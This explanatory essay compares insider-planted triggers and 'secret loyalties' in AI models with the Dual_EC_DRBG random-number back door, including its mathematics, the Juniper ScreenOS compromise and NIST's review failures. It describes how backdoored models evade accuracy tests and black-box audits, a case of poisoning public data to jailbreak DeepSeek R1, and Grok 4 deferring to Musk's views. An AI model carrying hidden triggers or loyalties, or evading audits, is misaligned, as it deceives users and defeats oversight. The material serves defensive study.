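# Insider-planted triggers in AI models and the lessons of the Dual_EC_DRBG back door

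## What is a planted trigger, and why compare a model with a random number generator?

A planted trigger is an input or condition that switches on behaviour someone has deliberately hidden in an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Until the model meets the trigger, it behaves like any similar model. The people who build a model are best placed to hide such behaviour in it, and there is a precedent for this worry in cryptography. In 2006 the United States government published a standard for generating random numbers, which encryption depends on. The standard included an algorithm named Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short. Whoever chose two of the algorithm's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. The constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's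 own.

The random number generator Dual EC and a model with a planted trigger each contain a back door, a hidden feature that gives whoever knows of it a power that other users do not have. The back door in Dual EC let someone who held a secret number predict the generator's output. If a web browser had used Dual EC to make the secret key for a banking session, the key would have looked random to the customer, the bank and any ordinary thief, but the holder of the secret number could have worked it out after seeing a little of the generator's public output. A planted trigger instead lets whoever knows it change the behaviour of a model that everyone else finds unremarkable.

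The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency whose technical standards many software makers adopt, published the standard. In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, announced that the algorithm could contain a back door, but NIST kept it. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, and NIST advised against using Dual EC. The following April, NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence.

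### How people make a model

Everything a model does depends on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes a model as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the number that gives the strength of one connection. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After a very large number of examples, the model can write an essay or a computer program. A model can have billions of weights, and no engineer sets them by hand.

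In ordinary software, a back door is a passage of code, and a reviewer who reads the right lines may catch it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that behaviour a model has learned from tampered data leaves no such passage to flag. The behaviour is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

Many people handle a model before the public does. Developers and data workers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips train the model on this material for weeks or months, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, staff refine the base model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They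 test the model between rounds of this work until it meets their specification. Engineers then connect it to other software, such as a chat interface and a filter for harmful requests. Developers may release the model by selling access online or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Sometimes different companies carry out different stages.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a model's data, code, training or weights, from a contractor who labels examples to a chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both senior and junior insiders. Senior leaders can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with the data and the weights, and their actions attract less notice.

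### What a trigger does

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested the wrong city. An altered version did the same unless the question came with a particular short phrase, called the trigger, which made the model agree with whatever the user had suggested.

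The attack success rate of such a model is the fraction of test questions containing the trigger on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. In a working back door, it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the fraction of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. A well-hidden back door does not change clean accuracy, which is about 0.88 for these models, so an examiner who measured only accuracy would not detect it. To find the trigger phrase by testing, the examiner would have to guess it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10<sup>16</sup> four-word sequences, and a machine trying a million per second would need about three centuries to test them all.

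*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a planted trigger to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid malicious behaviour in a neural network's weights and used a specific input sequence to activate it. Later researchers extended the work to language models. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, or a sign of which organisation is using the model. The response can be text or an action, since many models now work as agents that run commands and use other software. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies triggers that cause such actions.

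### Planted by an insider, by an outsider, or by nobody

Poisoning means planting behaviour in a model through its training data, and it does not always take an insider. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the developer is honest, and the attacker does not know the training recipe and can only add a little data to the pretraining material. Banerjee and Aarne report a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could afterwards get past its safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it generally takes inside access. An insider can also see which checks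 the company runs.

Models also fail on odd inputs when nobody has tampered with them. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a model give the wrong answer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such examples as widespread in classifiers, the models that sort inputs into categories, and notes that an input which activates a planted back door can also count as one. An investigator can therefore infer little about intent from a single strange failure. A planted trigger differs in that somebody arranged the failure and knows how to produce it at will.

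A model can also develop goals by itself during training, such as a drive for self-preservation that no developer wanted. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, distinguishes the origin of a hidden motive from its content, which people often confuse. A model could favour a company's chief executive because an employee tampered with the training data, or because a badly designed reward encouraged it. Something like the accidental version may already have occurred. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of where it came from.

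The origin of a behaviour matters to a defender even when the behaviour looks the same. As the LessWrong essay argues, a person who tampers with a model needs access to the data or the code, may leave traces in logs, and can fear punishment. A defender can use none of this against an accident of training. But a person can also study the company's audits and adapt to them, which makes deliberate tampering harder to catch in that respect. Banerjee and Aarne list one case that falls between the two, in which a model with unwanted goals tampers with the training of its successor.

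### From a preset response to a general disposition

The Peru model responds to one preset cue with one preset action. A secret loyalty is far broader. It is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, calls that actor the "principal" and gives a hostile state and an AI company executive as examples.

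*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the conference paper, describes two measures by which fixed triggers and secret loyalties can be compared. Activation breadth ranges from a single password to a model that assesses every conversation for an opening. Action space breadth ranges from one scripted action to whatever would best serve the principal in the situation. A fixed trigger is narrow on both measures, while a full secret loyalty is broad on both. A loyalty that lies dormant until someone enters a password has narrow activation but a broad action space.

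Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, likens a fixed trigger to a reflex, because the attacker decides in advance what the model will do and when. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only the goal and the model chooses the actions, so the model needs some internal representation of who the principal is and what would help them. This is much harder for the model, and probably for the attacker too.

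*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment that falls between the two ends of the scale. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, occurring only under a private activation condition. If a user showed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, their models encouraged the user to act; otherwise they behaved as normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of those that resembled them but did not. Such a loyalty can therefore be trained in the laboratory, though it is less reliable than a fixed trigger, which worked nearly every time when Lamerton and Roger trained one for comparison. Whether current methods can produce a loyalty at the broad end of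 the scale is an open question in the research agenda.

Banerjee and Aarne regard a constant political bias as the least worrying form of tampering, because an evaluator can expose it by repeatedly asking about politics. Breadth alone therefore does not make hidden behaviour hard to find. The difficulty arises when the behaviour does not appear during the test.

### Some terms from cryptography

A computer's random number generator takes a starting value from unpredictable physical events and expands it, by a fixed procedure, into a long stream of numbers. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain that anyone who knows the starting value can follow the same procedure and get the same stream. The starting value must therefore stay secret, and nobody should be able to work it out from the generator's output. This matters because programs send some of those numbers openly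 over the network and use others as secret keys. A poor generator may produce some numbers too often, like a loaded die. The Dual EC generator had that sort of bias too, but its more serious defect was that its maker could predict its output.

A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. A printed telephone directory is a small-scale example, since finding a person's number takes seconds but finding the person behind a number could take days. If the publisher kept a second copy sorted by number, that copy would be a trapdoor, which is secret knowledge that makes the hard direction easy. Customers couldn't tell from the printed book whether the second copy existed. Dual EC uses a one-way function of this general kind, built from points on a curve.

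Public and private keys put the same imbalance to honest use. They work like a letterbox that anyone can post through but only the owner can open. The owner publishes the public key, and strangers use it to encrypt messages. The private key decrypts them, and working it out from the public key would mean reversing a one-way function.

The last two terms describe how much of a model an examiner can see. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, although nobody can recognise a problem just by reading through billions of weights.

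### Why the comparison is apt, and where it strains

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has held back and finds it as accurate as the firm promised. But the firm may have built in a mechanism by which a slight change to any application guarantees approval, and could sell that service to applicants. Random spot checks would miss the mechanism because the altered applications are so rare among ordinary ones.

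Users of Dual EC depended on its makers in much the same way. Bernstein and colleagues describe a chain in which ordinary people rely on software, software developers rely on ready-made cryptographic libraries, and library writers mostly trust a standards body because checking the research literature themselves would take too long. AI products have similar chains. A shop's customer-service chatbot may run on a model that another company trained, partly on data from strangers. In both chains, the original maker may know something about the product that nobody further down can discover by using it. Goldwasser and colleagues relate their own work to both Dual EC and kleptography, the study of cryptographic systems altered so that only the person who altered them can exploit them.

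The comparison has limits. NIST published Dual EC in full, so anyone could have had the equivalent of white-box access. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the mathematics guarantees that a "skeleton key" to the generator exists, which left only the question of whether anyone had kept it. Nothing guarantees that a model contains a trigger, so an examiner has to ask whether there is one at all. Whoever held the Dual EC key could also be sure that it worked, whereas Lamerton and Roger, with full control of the training, produced a loyalty that appeared about seven times in ten. Finally, the holder of the key only had to listen to existing traffic, while a trigger has to reach the model before it does anything.

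## How did the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG work, and who could use it?

Dual EC keeps one secret number, its state. Whenever a program needs random bytes, the generator does two calculations with the state, one for the output that the program receives and one for a new state to replace the old one. The output should not reveal the state, and for most people it does not. But someone who knows how two of the published constants are related can use about one block of output to find the next state and predict the output that follows.

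### The two calculations

The constants are P and Q, two points on an elliptic curve. The basic version of Dual EC uses a curve that NIST named P-256. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) gives the form of its equation as y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p). Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means that both sides have the same remainder when divided by p. A point is a pair of whole numbers, x and y, that satisfies the equation. Each number takes up to 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

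Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on such a curve to get a third. Adding s copies of P together gives the point sP. A computer can find sP quickly, even when s has more than seventy digits, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP. Cryptographers call recovering s the discrete logarithm problem, and its difficulty makes the calculation one-way.

Let s be the current state, and let x(sP) stand for the x-coordinate of the point sP. Then the generator calculates:

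- output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits
- next state = x(sP)

An eavesdropper who sees the output cannot work back to s. But the next state depends on sP, and there is a way to get from sQ to sP without ever knowing s. Suppose the eavesdropper knows the number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in 2007. The number d is the trapdoor. Whoever creates the constants can have it for nothing, by choosing d first and calculating one point from the other. Anyone who receives only the finished points has to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find it.

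The same thing happens with small numbers if we replace multiplying points with raising numbers to powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q = 2 and d = 5, so that P = 2<sup>5</sup> = 32, and let the state be 9.

1. The output is 2<sup>9</sup> = 512, which leaves a remainder of 7. The eavesdropper sees the 7.
2. The next state is 32<sup>9</sup>, which leaves 41. The generator keeps this number secret.
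3. The eavesdropper raises 7 to the power of d. The result, 7<sup>5</sup> = 16,807, also leaves 41.
4. The next output will be 2<sup>41</sup>, which leaves 72. The eavesdropper can calculate it before the generator does.

The eavesdropper never learned that the state had been 9. With numbers this small, anyone could find d by trying successive powers of 2 until 32 came up. On P-256 there are about 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities, and even the best published shortcuts require far too much computation.

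The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, which the attacker has to guess. Those bits have 65,536 possible values, but about half of them give an x that belongs to no point on the curve. Each remaining x belongs to two points, which are mirror images and lead to the same next state, so the attacker needs to try only one of them. That leaves about 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>) candidates. For each one, the attacker multiplies by d, computes the next output and compares it with what the generator sends. Each additional dropped bit would have doubled this work, and Bernstein and colleagues point out that dropping far more bits would have closed the back door.

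### Who could know d

Nobody has published the value of d for the standard constants. In the P-256 version, P is the curve's usual reference point, so suspicion falls on whoever chose Q, which came from the NSA.

The NSA also supplied the starting values, or seeds, from which the curves were derived, and for years cryptographers wondered whether it had picked curves with a hidden weakness. That suspicion is now largely gone. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the origin of the seeds, which its *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) summarizes as "It's just timestamps". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the finding by writing his own version of the procedure, which fed the time of day in 1997 and 1998 to a common random number function. He could not explain why about half of the qualifying seeds never appeared in the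 standard.

The discovery has no bearing on Q. If anything, a sound curve makes the Dual EC back door more exclusive, because it stops outsiders from calculating d, while the person who chose Q does not need to calculate it.

Anyone who learned to solve discrete logarithms on P-256 could also find d and use the back door. Mattke (2026) writes in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else* that the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre know of a discovery they will not describe. Mattke connects it with 15 March 2027, when Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that vouch for websites. Because the discovery is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it would help anyone find d.

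### The 2007 revision

The standard lets a program mix extra data, such as the time of day, into the generator at the start of each request for random bytes. In the June 2006 version, this often blocked the attack, as Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. The generator scrambled the extra data and combined the result with s before multiplying by P. The attacker could still use d to get sP, but did not know s itself. Even if the attacker knew exactly what the extra data was, there is no obvious way to get from sP to the point that the altered s would give.

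Adding new data did not block the attack if a program requested more than 30 bytes at once. The program received bytes from two successive outputs with no new data added between them, so the attacker could use the first to find the state that produced the second.

In March 2007 NIST published a revised version with one more step. At the end of each request, the generator replaced s with x(sP) before any new data could arrive. An attacker who knows d can compute this new s, and then only needs to guess the extra data and mix it in as the generator does to keep predicting the output. Unpredictable data would still defeat the attack, but in the programs that Checkoway and colleagues studied, the extra data was either absent or potentially guessable.

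The official purpose of the new step was "backtracking resistance", meaning that someone who steals the current state should not be able to work out earlier random numbers. The 2006 version had a small weakness in this respect, because a stolen state exposed the latest output until the program made its next request. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and faster fix, which was to mix in the extra data right after producing the output and then update the state. This would have protected the latest output without helping anyone who knew d.

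That makes the choice look suspicious but does not establish a motive. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, on the researchers' website, leaves open whether anyone intended the revision to help an attacker. The revision also had less practical effect than the mathematics might suggest. None of the attacks the researchers carried out in 2014 depended on it, and Microsoft's software accidentally discarded the result of the extra step.

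### Tests on real software

A person who knows d also needs some of the generator's output. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the system that encrypts most web traffic, provides it. When a browser connects to a server, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, along with a session identifier of up to 32 bytes, which is often random too. The server also generates a secret number that the two sides use to derive the session key. If the public bytes and the secret number both come from Dual EC, an eavesdropper who knows d can use the public bytes to find the secret number.

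Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, doubted that this was practical. In May 2014 he said that he had challenged critics to generate their own constants and recover real data, and that "No one has done it yet". Checkoway and colleagues had done so in a paper posted the month before. They had no way to learn the d behind the standard constants, so they made new constants with their own d, put them into four widely known TLS libraries, and attacked the connections those libraries made. For three of the libraries, they first had to find the constants in the compiled program.

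The libraries were two versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and a government-certified edition of the free library OpenSSL. A bug stopped the OpenSSL edition from running with Dual EC switched on, so the researchers fixed it first. The times below are the longest each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Software | What the attacker could see | Longest time (minutes) |
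|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | A full 30-byte block and part of the next | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | 28 bytes | 63.96 |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | 28 bytes | 62.97 |
| SChannel, using one connection | A partly altered session identifier | 182.64 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, extra data known | A full block and part of the next | 0.02 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, exact microsecond unknown | A full block and part of the next | 83.32 |

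Most of the variation in attack time comes from small programming choices with no obvious connection to security. BSAFE-C took its session identifier and its 28 public bytes from one continuous run of output, so the attacker always had a complete block and needed about two seconds. BSAFE-Java revealed only the 28 bytes, two short of a complete block, so the attacker had to guess 16 more bits, which multiplied the work by 65,536. OpenSSL was the only library that mixed in extra data, and each bit of that data the attacker could not predict doubled the time.

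An attacker could speed up the attacks by buying more computers. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 processors would finish most of them within a minute. Except against OpenSSL, an attack typically used less than a dollar's worth of electricity. The method also works on traffic recorded long before. With some types of digital signature, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

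The researchers could not tell how many real connections were open to the attack. Dual EC was the default in both versions of BSAFE. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* describes a scan of 21.8 million servers, in which fewer than 1% showed signs of BSAFE-Java. About 12% showed signs of SChannel, but Windows uses Dual EC only if somebody selects it. The researchers could break BSAFE-C in seconds, but they found no way to recognise it from outside.

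### Extended Random

The 28-byte limit in TLS increased the computation needed for an attack 65,536-fold. This mattered little to someone attacking one connection but was serious for someone who wanted to read millions. In April 2008, Eric Rescorla, of the firm RTFM, and Margaret Salter, of the NSA, proposed an optional addition to TLS named Extended Random. The US Department of Defense paid for the work. Extended Random would have removed the extra computation by letting browsers and servers exchange longer public random values.

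According to Project Bullrun's *Extended Random*, the extra bytes would have cut the attack from about 2<sup>31</sup> steps back to about 2<sup>15</sup>. They would also have included part of the next output block, letting the attacker check each guess immediately. The effect would have been greater still for the versions of Dual EC that use larger curves, which produce blocks of 46 or 63 bytes. Extended Random would have made the attack on those versions feasible, whereas 28 bytes alone leave far too much to guess.

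The proposal's stated reason was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and Lange found no security benefit in this. The existing values are already so long that a server could generate a billion billion of them with a negligible chance of repeating one. Project Bullrun records two suggested explanations: the NSA wrongly believed that longer values would make TLS safer, or it wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. The published evidence does not show which is correct.

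Extended Random never became a standard. Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE-Java that was disabled but worked when they enabled it. They had no evidence that RSA Security had ever shipped a version with it enabled. An earlier survey of internet traffic had found requests for it in about one connection in 77,000.

### Juniper's firewalls

The researchers demonstrated the attacks on TLS using constants they had planted themselves. In 2012 somebody planted new constants in a commercial product, and its maker shipped them to customers for more than three years.

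Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold firewalls under the name NetScreen. Organisations used them to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what happened to the firewalls' operating system, ScreenOS, by reverse-engineering dozens of its versions.

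Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008 with two apparent precautions. First, it used its own Q instead of the NSA's. That helps only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it generated the point. Second, ScreenOS was meant to use Dual EC only to supply starting values for another, unrelated generator, and to send out only that generator's output. This should have been enough by itself, because an attacker would never see the raw Dual EC output that the attack requires.

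A bug defeated this. The program was supposed to run the second generator until a counter reached 32, producing 32 bytes. But the routine that fetched the starting values from Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the second generator never ran. The routine also left its raw Dual EC output in the memory where the rest of ScreenOS collected its random numbers, so the firewall used that output instead. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS to government standards missed the bug. Several experienced researchers also missed it, though they knew something was probably wrong with the routine, until their colleague Willem Pinckaers spotted it.

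The same 2008 release made two other changes that helped an attacker. It increased the length of the random number that a firewall sends openly when setting up a VPN, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no security advantage in going beyond 20. ScreenOS also began to generate these public numbers in advance. As a result, the public number for a connection was usually generated before the secret one, and an eavesdropper could often break a connection without having recorded any others. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, but the researchers could not determine why from the software alone.

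Then, some time before August 2012, an intruder changed the x-coordinate of Q in Juniper's source code, along with the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper built the new value into its official releases. Using the back door now required the d for the new point, which the intruder presumably had, so the d for Juniper's original point was no longer of use to anyone who might have known it. The firewalls' output looked as random as before, so neither Juniper nor its customers could have found the change by testing it.

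In October 2013, after NIST had advised against using Dual EC, Juniper said publicly that ScreenOS was safe because it used Juniper's own points and passed the output through a second generator. But by then ScreenOS was shipping with the intruder's Q, and the second generator had not run for five years.

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS. It gave few details, but researchers compared the repaired software with the old and saw that Q had changed. *Juniper* (2015), a record of Twitter conversations from two days after the announcement, already includes the theory that somebody had taken over an American back door. Checkoway and colleagues later tested the back door by buying a NetScreen device, installing a Q whose d they knew, and decrypting three kinds of VPN connection, each from its own traffic alone. The attack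 would have failed against some configurations, such as an older type of connection that also relied on a strong shared password.

### Who was responsible

Juniper has never named the intruders. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to change Juniper's source code. Later that year, two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had concluded the Chinese government was behind the intrusion, but they would not describe the evidence (reprinted in Claims Journal, *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products*, 2020).

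The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which relies on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document Bloomberg reviewed. These sources attribute the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In 2012 the group stole a file of ScreenOS code from an engineer's computer. Juniper noticed the theft but thought the hackers were after trade secrets. The hackers soon returned without Juniper realising, reached the server where it prepared new releases, and altered Q there. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it opposed all cyberattacks, as well as accusations made without conclusive evidence.

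The attribution is plausible and comes from people close to the investigation, but no one has published the technical evidence for it. The hackers also left a secret password that let them log in to the firewalls. Bloomberg dates the password to 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013, and the software is the more reliable evidence. Nobody has shown publicly whether the hackers decrypted anyone's traffic, and Juniper warned customers that they would have no way to tell.

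A 2016 Juniper message seen by Reuters described the company's adoption of Dual EC as a "customer requirement". A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the Department of Defense, which had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected back door when they added the algorithm. The department would not discuss the matter. Juniper's letter says only that the company relied on NIST's standards. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

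In its letter Juniper also insisted that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided by the use of Dual_EC_DRBG". That may be true of how the hackers got in. But once they could edit the source code, they could change the product as an employee could, and Dual EC made it much easier to plant a back door. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding a comparable back door to a product without one would generally require a series of large changes and carry a greater risk of discovery. ScreenOS already contained the necessary code, so replacing one constant, Q, was enough to transfer control of the back door to the hackers. Juniper's first repair, in December 2015, restored its original Q and left Dual EC running, which returned the back door to anyone who knew the original d, if such a person existed. Juniper announced the removal of Dual EC from ScreenOS in 2016.

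## Why did standards review let Dual_EC_DRBG through?

NIST approved Dual EC in June 2006, although the people drafting the standard had already heard about its two main defects, a possible back door and a bias that made some outputs slightly more likely than others. Either would have been a good reason to leave the algorithm out. Reviewers found the problems in time, but NIST handled their warnings badly.

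Much of the evidence comes from an inquiry that NIST requested after the Snowden disclosures. Seven outside experts, the Committee of Visitors, questioned NIST's staff in 2014, and each wrote a report. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's main advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contains all seven reports, minutes of the meetings, and the board's recommendations. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who helped write the standard, briefed the experts and has given public talks about what went wrong.

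### One text, three standards

Work on the standard began in 1998 in X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). It made little progress until 2003, when Kelsey joined and the committee added Dual EC to its draft, X9.82. Kelsey recalls in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* that the project eventually became mainly a US government effort, with staff from NIST and the NSA doing most of the work. The draft offered four generators, two designed by NIST and two, including Dual EC, supplied by the NSA.

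In 2005 NIST began turning the ANSI X9 draft into its own standard, Special Publication 800-90. The X9 process was slow, and it was hard to get comments from academics because ANSI sells its documents. But the same people wrote both versions, and the text was essentially the same.

Dual EC also reached the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. By the summer of 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved ISO's own draft on random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Most of the comments were small corrections. Bernstein and colleagues found that only the United States objected to the whole document, saying it lacked depth. The US delegation attached a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, which included Dual EC with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO issued a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.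 In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had privately called its push for the algorithm in the international body "a challenge in finesse".

A software developer could find Dual EC in standards from three respected organisations. But all three standards drew on the same draft, so their agreement was much weaker evidence of quality than it seemed.

### Early questions about Q

NIST held a public workshop on the draft in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. Dual EC was far slower than the other generators, but Johnson justified this by saying that it gave "increased assurance". The argument was that its security rested on one well-studied mathematical problem.

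On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. Anyone who had kept that private key could easily calculate d, the number that opens the back door. Johnson added that the designers could instead have generated Q as a second standard reference point, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. Kelsey forwarded the reply to a NIST colleague the same day, but wrote in 2014 that he had not caught its significance at the time.

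Two other members of the X9 discussions, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, had worked out the back door by January 2005. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that specialised in elliptic curve cryptography. On 21 January the company filed a provisional patent application that described the back door and explained how to use it against web traffic. Project Bullrun's *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* quotes a passage about giving "trusted law enforcement agents" access in this way. The application also described how to prevent the back door by calculating Q from an arbitrary string of text with a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can steer the result. Someone who generates Q like this has no practical way to learn d, and anyone else can check Q by repeating the calculation.

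The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005, and an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy in February 2006. NSA staff therefore had a written description of the back door four months before NIST approved the algorithm, whatever the agency knew when it designed Dual EC. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST's approval, and Certicom did nothing to draw attention to it. Brown later wrote that he had tried to make the possibility of a back door known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He had expected publicity to persuade X9 and NIST to withdraw the default points.

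According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the X9 committee in 2005, two years before he and Dan Shumow announced it publicly. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q in a "secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices that used those points to qualify for government certification, and it said that other users could reasonably generate their own points.

Kelsey remembers that the back door did not seem like a real threat to the committee, and that at least one company had already built a product with the original points. He now thinks the obvious choice would have been to replace them with points that anyone could verify. Instead the committee kept them and added instructions for generating others. As far as NIST knew in 2013, nobody had followed those instructions. Juniper had been using its own point Q since 2008, but it has never shown that it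 generated Q in the verifiable way.

### The bias, and why fixing it would have closed the back door

NIST released its draft on 16 December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was more biased than Johnson's presentation had acknowledged. Gjøsteen thought the practical effect was modest, but considered such a flaw unacceptable in a generator whose security was supposed to come from mathematics. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Eindhoven University of Technology improved the attack and called the generator insecure.

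The bias arises because Dual EC throws away too little of each x-coordinate. About 32,768 valid x-coordinates could have produced a given output, and these are the candidates an attacker has to try. The exact count for each output is typically about 128 above or below that figure. Outputs with more valid x-coordinates appear slightly more often, so the probabilities vary by about 0.4%. An observer who counts the valid x-coordinates for enough outputs can tell the generator from a truly random source.

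Dropping more bits would have reduced the bias, because the variations average out over more candidates. Each extra dropped bit shrinks the relative variation by a factor of about 1.4 and doubles the number of candidates that somebody who knows d must try. If Dual EC had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, the variation would have been about one part in 18 billion billion, and the holder of d would have faced about 2<sup>127</sup> candidates, far more than any computer could try. But the generator would have been even slower, because each calculation would have produced roughly half as many random bytes.

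NIST could have made this change without accusing anyone. But according to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven visitors, the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. The published standard offered only an optional workaround in an appendix. Felten says the link between the bias and the back door came to light later, so NIST may not have realised what it was giving up. He and another visitor, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, raise the possibility that the NSA opposed the fix to preserve the back door.

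### The question NIST asked

Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 brought wider attention to a problem previously known to committee members and described in patent files. In his essay *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, published that November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised readers not to use the algorithm "under any circumstances". NIST replied to him that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. Kelsey had received Johnson's email three years earlier. Preneel calls NIST's response evasive and argues that it should have investigated who generated P and Q and told the public.

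In 2014, NIST's staff told the visitors that the agency had asked itself "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", where "trapdoor" meant the back door as a whole. They thought by then that it should have asked "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could ..."

Ferguson had shown mathematically in 2005 that Dual EC could have a back door. Whether the NSA had kept d, however, depended on events inside a secret agency. The NSA would have had no reason to admit keeping d, and it could not have proved that it hadn't, since nobody can demonstrate that they have forgotten a number. NIST could therefore rely only on its favourable opinion of the NSA.

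Leaving the algorithm out would also have done little harm, because the standard contained three other generators, all of them much faster. Felten argues that including Dual EC would have been a mistake even if NIST had known that the NSA was innocent. A standard has to earn the confidence of people who do not share NIST's trust in the NSA, and many cryptographers avoided Dual EC on the public evidence alone.

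### Why the warnings carried so little weight

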